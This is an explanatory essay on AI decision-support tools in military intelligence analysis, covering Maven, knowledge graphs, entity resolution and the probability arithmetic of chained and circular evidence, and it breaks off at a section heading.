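# Opaque AI tools in military intelligence analysis and the explanations analysts need

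## What intelligence analysts do and where AI tools come in

Military intelligence analysts turn reports about an adversary, or about anything else that may affect an operation, into judgements that a commander can use. The reports come from people, intercepted communications, satellites, drones and published sources, and they are usually incomplete. Armed forces are giving analysts more AI decision support, which is software that finds, links, ranks or summarises information but leaves the judgement to a person. The newest tools present their results in fluent prose. An analyst may receive a paragraph stating that a company supplies an enemy unit, and have no easy way to tell whether the statement is based on ten good reports or on one doubtful connection between two names.

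### The intelligence cycle

Textbooks and military doctrine usually describe the work as a cycle. Versions differ in how they divide it up, but a common one has five steps:

1. Direction: a commander or a staff asks a question, such as where an enemy brigade gets its fuel, and decides how urgent it is.
2. Collection: units and agencies gather material that might answer it, for instance by photographing a depot from space, intercepting radio traffic or talking to a driver.
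3. Processing: specialists and software put the raw material into a form that an analyst can use. They translate, transcribe, label images and enter names in databases.
4. Analysis: the analyst compares the material, weighs it and writes a judgement.
5. Dissemination: the judgement goes to whoever asked, and the next question starts the cycle again.

Real work is less orderly, and analysts often send for more material halfway through writing.

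The analyst's main job is to produce the judgement in the fourth step. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, says that decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to people who can look where they cannot. A military planner, for example, cannot go and observe an enemy's missiles, so the planner can rarely check what the analyst writes and has to act on it anyway.

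Some questions allow a firmer judgement than others. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that more information would supply. A mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, has no definite answer, so the analyst can only work out which events to watch for and how they might relate. Who supplies fuel to a brigade is a puzzle in principle, but an analyst may be unable to solve it before an operation starts because the adversary hides information and the available sources are contradictory or out of date.

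Analysts' usual problem used to be too little information. According to Dstl, they now receive so much, so fast and in so many forms, that they struggle to judge how accurate any single item is. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that an executive of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His figure is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it explains why armed forces wanted software for the third step of the cycle and why that software has since gradually spread to the fourth.

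### From link charts to knowledge graphs

Many intelligence questions are about connections, such as who commands whom, who pays for what, or which company a lorry belongs to. Analysts study these connections using link analysis. They record each person, organisation, place or piece of equipment as a separate entity, and each stated relation between two entities, such as "works for" or "supplied", as a link. A link chart shows the entities as symbols and the links as lines between them.

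Suppose that, according to one report, a driver saw lorries from Velin Transport unloading fuel at the Harsk depot on 3 March. The analyst records two entities, Velin Transport (an organisation) and the Harsk depot (a place), and one link between them, "supplied". The record should also include the date and the report number. If, according to a second report, the 14th Brigade collects fuel from Harsk every week, the analyst adds a third entity and a second link, and the chart shows a path from the company to the brigade. Neither source reported that Velin Transport fuels the brigade. An analyst can reach that conclusion by following the path, but only if both links hold. A chain is a series of links that must all hold for a conclusion to follow by that route.

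According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, US analysts pursuing al-Qaeda in the early 2000s listed targets in Excel and drew the connections between people in PowerPoint, but neither program helped much. In 2011 Cukor helped bring a data platform from the software company Palantir to Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. It combined data from different sources, including fingerprints and weather patterns, and the combined data once revealed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

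The successor to the link chart is the knowledge graph, a database that stores entities and the links between them. Its basic unit is a triple of an entity, a kind of link and another entity, such as (Velin Transport, supplied, Harsk depot). Whoever sets up the graph also chooses an ontology, a list of the kinds of entity and link it can contain. The advantage over a chart is that software can search it. A query can search millions of triples, which hundreds of people may have entered over many years, and return every company within two links of the 14th Brigade. The disadvantage is that analysts who query a graph often have not read the reports behind it, whereas those who drew charts by hand usually had.

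### What the AI tools do

Developers increasingly build these tools on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model writes by repeating that prediction. With suitable instructions and documents, the same model can list the names in a report, answer a question about it or summarise it.

The first function analysts use is entity extraction. Software marks the names in a report and sorts them by type. Many tools also extract the relations between the names, so the driver's report becomes a triple without anyone typing it in. Fortune (2024) described a commercial product from Primer AI, a company that lists two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers. The product searches sources in 100 languages, including posts on Telegram and Reddit, and helps pick out "key people, organizations, locations".

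The extracted names then need entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same entity. One report has "Velin Transport", another has "Velin Trans JSC", and a third has a spelling transliterated from another alphabet. A typical program compares spellings, addresses, telephone numbers and dates, scores how well two records match, and merges them if the score passes a threshold that somebody has set. The merged entity has all the links of both records.

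Once the graph and the reports are in order, an analyst can search them. An ordinary search returns documents. In a newer kind of search, the analyst types a question such as "Who supplies fuel to the 14th Brigade?", the software retrieves passages and triples that seem relevant, and a language model uses them to write an answer. CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions in everyday language and gets back information and proposed courses of action. The demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning at the time.

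Link suggestion software may propose a link between Velin Transport and another haulier if the two share an address and a director, or if they repeatedly appear at the same depots in the same weeks. This is an inferred link, meaning one that the software adds by inference and that no source report states. It may well be correct, and finding such connections is a major reason analysts want the tool. But it has a different kind of support from the link in the driver's report, even where the screen shows both with identical lines.

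The written summary comes last. The analyst asks for a paragraph on Velin Transport, and a language model writes it from a selection of the reports, links and inferred links, including any errors left in them by the earlier steps.

### What is in service in late 2026

The best-known system is the US Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and which initially worked with drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" is still the name of a wider programme that includes software that recognises objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see the results, on a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Users can also choose a weapon and order a strike from the map. The version at US Central Command,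 which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. Critics suspected that AI was behind the US strike on a school in Minab during that war, but the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people.

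Outsiders know less about the parts of Maven that handle text. CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that list Maven Threads, which lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information. CSIS does not describe how Maven resolves entities or whether it suggests links, so it is unclear from its account how much of the sequence from extraction to summary runs inside the system. Anthropic's Claude powered these tools at first, but the language model may have changed. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would reach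 Maven users.

Officials are vague about which systems Maven replaced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that work on targets had previously taken "about eight or nine systems". By September the number was "six, eight, ten", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Neither account names the systems. The U.S. Army's training announcement, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, names one older system whose tasks Maven automates, the Command Post Computing Environment.

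The system's spread is better documented publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it and that a Pentagon memo would make it a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the defence budget. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October that all Marine Corps commands and organisations could now have it. The number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

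A command may also have Maven without having its latest tools. When DefenseScoop asked whether all the combatant commands had those tools, a Pentagon official would not discuss it (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The office in charge has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the change to 13 November. Within two weeks, experts were urging the office to tell the public as much as it had under its old name, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

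The public evidence on Maven is mostly about speed rather than the quality of analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed, volume and staffing, not error rates. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the US government, does address accuracy. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's Maven models can "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". However, NGA is assessing its own product, and its claim concerns objects in images, which is a very different task from identifying links between hauliers and brigades.

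Better evidence would be hard to get even with full access. Dstl ran experiments on analysts who worked with AI, but the experiments were less helpful than it had hoped. Few military personnel are available for controlled tests, and usually nobody can say what would have happened if a commander had decided differently.

NATO has its own version of Maven. Its operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, committed to the system in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The alliance's military headquarters announced this on 30 June, according to Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full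 operating capability with NATO*. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) dates the announcement to August, when the Joint Warfare Centre carried the story again.

The milestone means that a NATO agency found that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Separately, a NATO board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Outsiders can't tell from either step how often the system's answers are right. The system can run models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Its developers built more than 50 applications in it during 2025, and about 550 people have used it at the Joint Warfare Centre. The official in charge has also mentioned improvements to the system's ontology for use with AI models, which suggests that the models work on stored entities and links as well as plain text.

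Some agencies already circulate intelligence made largely by software. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in June 2025 that his agency sent out products that no human hands had touched, in a frame reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. The agency would not release the label, and nothing in Whitworth's description suggests that it shows readers what evidence supports the product. His successor said in May 2026 that a "blueprint" for an "AI first" agency was nearly ready, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

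The CIA is moving in the same direction. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) relies only on his speech and does not describe the report's subject or how people checked it.

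A mistake in such a product can affect decisions far up the chain of command. Earlier in 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. An analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons, and American forces were preparing to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which cited four unnamed people. What must an analyst be able to see before basing a judgement on a summary written by software?

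## How uncertain links add up to a conclusion

An analyst needs to see how good each link behind a summary is and, less obviously, to know how the links combine. A chain that needs four links to be true can probably fail even if each link is probably true, and two reports that agree may provide no more evidence than one. The arithmetic is short, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that people often get it wrong when they do it in their heads.

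### Weak, false and missing links

A weak link in a chain is one whose support is poor, old, copied or missing. If the driver who saw the Velin Transport lorries at the Harsk depot was half a mile away at dusk, the link "supplied" is weak, although the company may have made the delivery. A false link is a stated relation that does not exist, and its support may look excellent, for instance if an adversary has forged the invoices. A missing link is a relation that the conclusion depends on but nobody has recorded.

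An analyst can't tell that a link is false just by looking at it. With access to the reports, the analyst can see that they offer little support for the link, and often that is the only warning. A missing link doesn't give that warning because it isn't on the chart.

People are bad at allowing for missing information. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics used a diagram of reasons a car might not start to estimate how many of 100 breakdowns each reason would account for. One group's diagram had seven main branches, and another group's was the same but with three branches removed. The second group should have moved all the cases from those three branches into "all other problems", but they raised that category by only half as much as they should have. People who were not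 mechanics did worse. Heuer thinks missing information is probably harder to notice in intelligence work, where the questions are less concrete and gaps in the data are normal.

### A chain of four links

In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether a businessman, Marek Tolin, is helping to arm the 14th Brigade. A search of the knowledge graph finds a path between him and the brigade.

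| Link | Probability if the links above it hold | Probability that the chain holds this far |
|---|---|---|
| Tolin directs Ostra Components | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Ostra Components shipped the part | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The part fits a missile guidance unit | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| The guidance unit went to the 14th Brigade | 0.6 | 0.30 |

"Fits" here means that somebody built the part into the unit. If the evidence shows only that the part is the right size, the chain is missing a link.

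In 1,000 hypothetical cases with evidence exactly like this, Tolin directs the company in 900. In 720 of those, the company also shipped the part, in 504 the part also went into a guidance unit, and in about 302 the unit also reached the brigade. The probability that the whole chain holds is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30, even though each link is more likely true than false.

Each figure has to be the probability that its link is true if the earlier links are true. An analyst who estimates the four links separately and then multiplies can be far off. Suppose the same four figures were separate estimates. In 100 cases, the first link would fail in 10, the second in 20, the third in 30 and the fourth in 40. If no two failures fell in the same case, the chain would fail in all 100. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the chain would fail in only 40 and hold in 60.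 The separate figures are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.6 that the whole chain holds.

Links are likely to overlap when they share evidence. If the third and fourth links both come from one captured logbook, both depend on the logbook being genuine. The fourth link is then much more probable once the analyst assumes the third is true, so multiplying separate estimates for the two would make the chain look weaker than it is.

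The 0.30 is the probability that every link in the chain holds. The conclusion could still be true if a link fails. For example, Tolin might be helping to arm the brigade through a second company. If the analyst gives that a probability of 0.2 when the chain fails, the probability of the conclusion is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2, or 0.44. The chain's probability is therefore the minimum probability of the conclusion. Disproving one link removes the chain's support but does not show that Tolin is innocent.

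### Why the weakest link matters

A chain can't be more probable than its least probable link. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's book, gives this rule for scenarios, and it caps the Tolin chain at 0.6 however probable the other links are. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, a mathematical treatment of evidence in court, Schum and Martin (1982) found that a weak link does as much damage at the end of an argument as at the start, though some people expect it to do less. This holds provided that each event depends only on the next one in the chain. Where the dependence is more complex, they found that every step can favour a conclusion while the evidence as a whole does not.

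An analyst who knows which link is weakest knows where better evidence would help most. Raising the brigade link from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the chain to 0.353, while raising the directorship by the same amount, from 0.9 to complete certainty, lifts it only to 0.336. Raising the brigade link to 0.9 would lift the chain to 0.45.

New evidence can also lower the chain's probability. If the analyst could settle the brigade link, there would be a 0.6 chance that the probability rises to 0.50 and a 0.4 chance that it falls to zero. Either result might change what a commander does. Settling the directorship would most likely raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.34, which probably wouldn't change the commander's decision. But looking up a director in a company register may take five minutes, while tracing a guidance unit may take months, so an analyst could sensibly start with the register.

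None of this is possible if the chart leaves out the strength of each link. Suppose the analyst, or the software, draws every link above 0.5 as a solid line. An unbroken path then joins Tolin to the brigade. The path would look the same if all four links were certain or if each had a probability of 0.51, even though the chain would hold with a probability of only about 0.07 in the second case. A reader can't tell these cases apart or work out which link to check.

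The same rule discards information about links below 0.5. Suppose three companies each have an independent 0.4 chance of being Tolin's route to the brigade. The chart shows no line for any of them, yet the probability that at least one is a real route is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.78. A chart drawn by this rule can therefore make a case look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

### Reports that go back to one source

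Analysts have good reason to trust a link more when a second report supports it, but only if that report is independent of the first. In circular reporting, several reports seem independent but go back to one source. A foreign intelligence service might tell two agencies the same thing, each agency might issue its own report, and a third agency might then cite both in a report of its own. Because agencies protect their sources' identities, an analyst may see three reports and no sign that they share a source.

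Suppose an analyst gives a claim an initial probability of 0.2, so that 20 of 100 such claims are true. A supporting report turns up for 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, so it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. Of the 100 claims, 16 true ones and 16 false ones then have a report, so one report raises the probability to 0.5.

If a second, independent report is just as informative, it turns up for 80 per cent of the 16 true claims and 20 per cent of the 16 false ones. About 13 true claims and 3 false ones then have both reports, so the probability that such a claim is true rises to 0.8. But if the second report merely copies the first, it turns up in all 32 cases and the probability stays at 0.5, however many more copies appear. An analyst who mistook four copies for four independent reports would put the probability above 0.98.

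Real cases often fall between full independence and pure copying. For example, two witnesses may have seen the same event but also talked afterwards. According to Schum and Martin, counting agreeing testimony twice does the most harm when the first witness is highly credible, because a second witness to the same event then has almost nothing to add. If the first witness could not see what happened, the second deserves full weight. An analyst therefore needs to know who got what from whom, which a count of reports doesn't show.

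The best-known case is that of an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on it in 2000 and 2001. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had such laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council in February 2003, citing four human sources.

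The presidential commission that investigated the failure found in 2005 that the judgement had depended almost entirely on Curveball, who had invented his story. Another of the four sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his reporting. American officers did not get to question Curveball properly until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

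Counting one source many times was only part of the problem. A knowledge graph that scored links by the number of supporting reports would have rated Curveball's claim very highly, since almost 100 reports came from him. But the defector, who did not copy Curveball, gave bad reports of his own, and these stayed in use after the agency had stopped believing him. Better records of who copied whom would therefore not have been enough.

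Officials then presented the result too firmly. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that material prepared for government statements "conveyed certainty without acknowledging the limitations of the intelligence" (quoted in Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*). The episode is now a textbook exercise in training analysts. Toniolo and colleagues consider it fundamental to evaluate provenance, the record of where information came from and what people or software did to it.

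### False links in large searches

Searching a large database for connections also produces many false links when real ones are rare, even if the error rate is small. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 people in a database belong to a smuggling network. A program flags 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 members and about 100 non-members. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged people are members, although the program classifies 99 per cent of the people in the database correctly.

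False alarms are a bigger problem when the program looks for links between people, because it has to compare pairs. There are almost 50 million pairs among 10,000 people, and only 45 among the 10 members of the network. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 500,000 false links. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 500, more than ten for every real pair.

The 10 in 10,000 is a base rate, which is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. People tend to ignore base rates. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* gives an example from the Vietnam War in which a pilot identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. In tests the pilot is right 80 per cent of the time, so many people put the probability that the jet was Cambodian at 80 per cent. But 85 per cent of the jets in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 encounters the pilot would correctly report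 12 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so the probability that the jet was Cambodian is 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

An analyst can make a search more accurate by first narrowing it to a group with a higher base rate. Suppose the analyst narrows the 10,000 people to 100 who telephoned a known smuggler, and all 10 members are among them. The same program now flags 9 members and about one other person, so roughly 91 per cent of those it flags are members. The analyst could also run a second test with the same error rates on the original 109 flagged people, which would leave about 8 members and one outsider. That works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both tests rely on the same faulty address list, the second will largely repeat the first one's errors.

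### Links that have expired

Links that describe states, such as "directs", "commands" and "is based at", can stop being true. A link that describes an event, such as "shipped the part on 4 May", stays true if it ever was. If nobody records that a state has ended, the link stays in the graph with all its original support, which may be excellent.

Suppose the analyst's evidence for Tolin's directorship is three years old, and about 15 per cent of directors in such companies leave each year. The probability that he has stayed throughout is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61. The probability that he is a director today therefore falls from 0.9 to about 0.55, and the probability of the whole chain falls from 0.30 to about 0.19, although no report has turned out to be wrong.

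A chain can fail to support its conclusion even when every link is or was true, because the links may have held at different times. If Ostra Components shipped the part in 2021 and Tolin became a director in 2023, he may have had nothing to do with the shipment. A chart without dates would not show this problem, but an analyst making conditional estimates would notice it, because they would have to ask whether the company shipped the part while Tolin was a director.

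In *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference*, Roth (2026) proposes a maritime intelligence system that attaches a confidence value, a source and a timestamp to every record of an event or relation. A language model would turn ordinary reports into these records. The stored dates and sources would at least let an analyst find the old links. However, if a record says a ship "is currently at" a port, its timestamp shows when somebody reported the ship there, and the ship may have sailed an hour later. Roth illustrates the design with two worked examples rather than a trial with analysts, so the paper offers evidence that such records are possible, but not that they improve judgements.

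### How people handle several uncertain steps

Psychologists studied chains like these well before anyone stored them in knowledge graphs. In December 1973, the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Performance* published a special issue on them. In that issue, Schum (1973), in *Concluding Comments About the Special Issue on Hierarchical Inference*, described each event as a link in an often lengthy chain from what people can observe to the hypotheses they want to judge. Another paper in the issue, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973), gave its name to a common shortcut in which people pick the most likely answer at one step and treat it as settled at the next.

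Heuer applied the idea to intelligence analysts, who he said tend to make a yes-or-no decision about an uncertain report. If they reject it, it plays no further part in their thinking. If they accept it, they treat it as certain and forget that they were only 70 or 80 per cent sure.

Heuer's example is a report that is 75 per cent likely to be true and, if true, makes some event 75 per cent likely. An analyst who makes the best guess, that the report is true, would put the event at 75 per cent. A more careful analyst might lower that to 60, but Heuer gives the correct answer as 56, which is 75 per cent of 75 per cent. However, 56 is the minimum, and 60 could be right, because the event might happen even if the report is false.

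According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, people often take another shortcut, judging a scenario by a rough average of its steps, so that strong steps seem to make up for weak ones. The four links in the Tolin chain have an average probability of 0.75, but the probability that all four hold is 0.30. Adding a fifth link with a probability of 0.95 would raise the average to 0.79 and lower the probability of the whole chain to 0.29. Someone who averages may therefore find a longer story more convincing, even though each extra uncertain step makes it less probable.

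The US Army Research Institute tested soldiers on problems of this kind. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems in which they had to identify an unknown enemy division. Sometimes the men received information about the division itself. At other times they learned only about a battalion, or a company within one, and had to reason upwards using probabilities the researchers supplied. The further the information was from the division, the more extreme their estimates were compared with the correct ones. The men took account of how informative each step was, but they underestimated how much certainty is lost from one step to the next.

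Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, studied unreliable sources and found more mixed results. The participants were 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. They were given 60 problems, each with two urns that held opposite mixtures of red and blue balls, such as 90 red and 10 blue in one and the reverse in the other. An agent reported the colours of five balls from one of the urns, and the men knew that the agent told the truth 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. They then chose the likelier urn and stated the odds.

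The participants almost always chose correctly. Their odds were mostly too low, but they rose relative to the correct odds as the agent became less reliable, and were generally too high with the 60 per cent agent. Of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they worked out odds from the reported balls and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability.

That method gives far too much weight to reports from poor sources. If an agent draws one ball from an urn that is either 95 per cent red or 95 per cent blue, and reports that it is red, the odds that it came from the mostly red urn are 19 to 1 when the agent always tells the truth. For an agent who tells the truth 60 per cent of the time, the method gives odds of about 11 to 1. The correct odds are only about 1.4 to 1, because such an agent would report red 59 times in 100 when drawing from the mostly red urn and 41 times in 100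 when drawing from the mostly blue one. An agent who told the truth half the time would provide no information, yet the method would still give 9.5 to 1.

Heuer cites this experiment to support a general claim that people remain overconfident even after discounting unreliable evidence. The results support that claim only for the least reliable sources. The finding is still concerning because many weak links depend on such sources. The participants were newly trained soldiers working on a puzzle, and experienced analysts might do better or worse.

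Correcting a mistake may not remove its effect either. Heuer describes experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. The researchers later told the participants that the feedback had been fake, but the participants' beliefs about their ability persisted. One possible reason is that they had already thought of explanations for their success or failure, and these still seemed plausible. An analyst who has built a theory around a link may similarly keep the theory after somebody deletes the link.

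### Where the numbers come from

Analysts rarely have the numbers this arithmetic requires. Nobody has a record of 1,000 cases like Tolin's. Heuer accepts that real problems involve many pieces of evidence with complicated relations between them, and that nobody can calculate the answer neatly. An analyst who writes "0.7" may be guessing, and the decimal can make the guess look like a measurement. Agencies have scales for expressing likelihood and grading sources, but a grade does not automatically give the probability that a particular link is true.

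One reply is that rough figures are often enough. Suppose each estimate in the Tolin chain could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. The chain's probability is then between 0.17 and 0.50. Even at the top of that range, the chain is only about as likely to hold as to fail. An analyst can therefore say that this chain alone does not make it probable that Tolin is arming the brigade, without defending the exact value of any of the four estimates. If the range were 0.3 to 0.8, the estimates would be too rough to decide the question.

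Analysts can also clarify a disagreement by putting numbers on their judgments. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer recalls arguing with a colleague for months over whether an important source was genuine or under hostile control. When he eventually asked for a number, the colleague said there was at least a 51 per cent chance of hostile control, while Heuer thought there was at least a 51 per cent chance that the source was genuine. Both had been saying "probably", but they agreed that the matter was very uncertain.

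Some experimental evidence suggests that judging each link in a chain separately helps, even when the numbers are subjective. Schum and Martin had 20 students at Rice University assess the evidence in 12 invented criminal cases over five and a half weeks, producing more than 16,000 numerical judgements. The students judged each case as a whole, then witness by witness, and then one detail at a time, such as how likely a witness would be to give this testimony if the defendant had been at the scene. When they had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads, they sometimes counted repeated testimony twice or treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed. These inconsistencies did not occur when they judged the details separately. The experiment could not show whether the separate judgements were also more accurate, because invented cases have no right answer to compare with.

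Johnson and Halpin came closer to testing accuracy in an exercise with intelligence officers. The officers read 50 messages about an enemy force and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some judged what each message implied about the enemy's immediate posture, and a computer combined those judgements into probabilities for the three courses of action. Officers with this help tended to give a higher probability to what the enemy actually did, and to identify it sooner. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities connecting one stage to the next, which they warned might have biased the comparison. Most of the officers expected such a system to make their work faster but not more accurate.

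## How AI summaries hide or create weak links

An analyst can judge the strength of a link only if the stored link still matches the report it came from. Software processes a report several times before the analyst sees a summary, and at each step it can drop a doubt or add something that no source reported. Suppose an invented report contains this sentence:

> According to one driver, M. Tolin possibly met an officer of the 14th Brigade at Harsk on 3 March, while lorries from Velin Transport were unloading there.

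This evidence is weak because the only witness was unsure, the man's first name is missing, and only the time and place connect him with the lorries. A few steps later, an analyst could still read that "Marek Tolin, director of Ostra Components, works with Velin Transport to supply the 14th Brigade".

### Extracting names and relations

If extraction software labels M. Tolin as a place, an analyst who later lists everyone seen at Harsk will not find him. Soldiers who tried out deepCOM, an experimental German analysis tool, ran into this problem. Three of them had planned to use its labels to find relevant texts but gave up because it labelled people as places and made similar mistakes (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, 2024).

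The software also stores the relation, probably as (M. Tolin, met, 14th Brigade). The brigade replaces "an officer", so a man who may have met one officer is now linked to the whole unit. The driver, the date and "possibly" also disappear unless the database has fields for them. *A2RAG* (2026), a paper on searching such databases, describes this as a general weakness of graphs made from text, which usually record who is related to what but often lack the qualifiers that determine whether an answer is right.

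Language models can make few outright errors at this step. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a check of 6,014 links that a model extracted while researching 100 questions. The check found that 2.4 per cent were faulty. Most of the faulty links were close to the evidence but went beyond it. Of all the links, 0.65 per cent had no basis in the text and 0.27 per cent had the wrong direction or meaning, including one that swapped a cause and its effect. If such errors fell at random, about one four-link chain in eleven would contain a faulty link. The check did not cover links the model had missed.

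Missed links can be much more common. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026), small models recovered about 71 per cent of the family relationships in a set of stories. At that rate, about a quarter of four-link chains would be complete.

Pronouns are one cause of these errors. *XGraphRAG* (2025), which presents a tool for tracing them, gives the example of a text that described how the European Commission, Israel and Hamas were related. The graph did not link the Commission to the other two, because the model could not follow a change of subject and pronoun. If the driver's next sentence began with "He", software might likewise fail to connect it with Tolin.

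Tidying the graph can also remove links. *SPIDER* (Addepalli, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a US Army research tool that extracted 8,603 triples from a set of invented military reports and then deleted about half of them as redundant. One of its rules compares triples that have the same subject and relation, and deletes the one whose object contains less information. Taken literally, this rule would delete one of two real meetings from the graph if Tolin had met two different people, although the developers wrote that the rules preserved accuracy.

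### Deciding who M. Tolin is

The graph already contains Marek Tolin, the director of Ostra Components. Entity resolution software scores his match with the "M. Tolin" in the new report at 0.7, above its threshold of 0.6, and merges the two. Suppose the driver saw Milan Tolin, a mechanic. The director's record would then wrongly show a meeting with the 14th Brigade, and his company would appear two links away from the brigade.

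Both links look sound. Ostra Components does have a director called Marek Tolin, and the driver did report a meeting. The error is in joining the two links, which a link chart usually doesn't show because it draws the merged person as a single symbol. An analyst who opened the driver's report would see the initial and might question the match, but the chart gives no reason to open it.

Software can also make the opposite mistake and split one entity into two. If the driver did see the director, but the software keeps "M. Tolin" as a separate person, the graph has no path from the company to the brigade. Addepalli and colleagues complained that earlier analysis tools would turn "the group of soldiers" and "they" into two entities. According to *MemGraphRAG* (2026), language models still often duplicate important entities or scatter them across unconnected parts of a graph, because they process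 each piece of text separately. Raising the threshold for a merge would prevent some false matches but cause more splits.

The software could instead store the uncertainty. Roth's maritime design would record a doubtful match as a "probabilistic merge" instead of forcing a yes or no. The graph would hold a probability of 0.7 that M. Tolin is the director and 0.3 that he is somebody else. If the analyst gives the driver's account of the meeting a probability of 0.5, and the two doubts are independent, the probability that the director met the officer is 0.35. After a forced merge, it would appear to be 0.5, or a certainty if the software had also dropped the word "possibly".

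The calculation has to track which facts depend on the same match. Suppose the driver's report contains three facts about M. Tolin. Either all three are about the director or none of them is, so the probability that all three are about him is still 0.7. Software that treated the facts as independent would multiply 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 and get about 0.34. The amount to track also grows quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no doubts about identity allow 1,024 versions of the graph.

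A stored probability is only useful if it is roughly right. Roth would get it by asking a language model whether two descriptions probably refer to the same person, but does not test how often such answers are correct. The idea is also hard to apply consistently. In one of Roth's examples, an alias links a missing sailor to the name on a bank card used in Florida. The link is given no probability, although the card could belong to another man with the same name.

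### Links that no source reported

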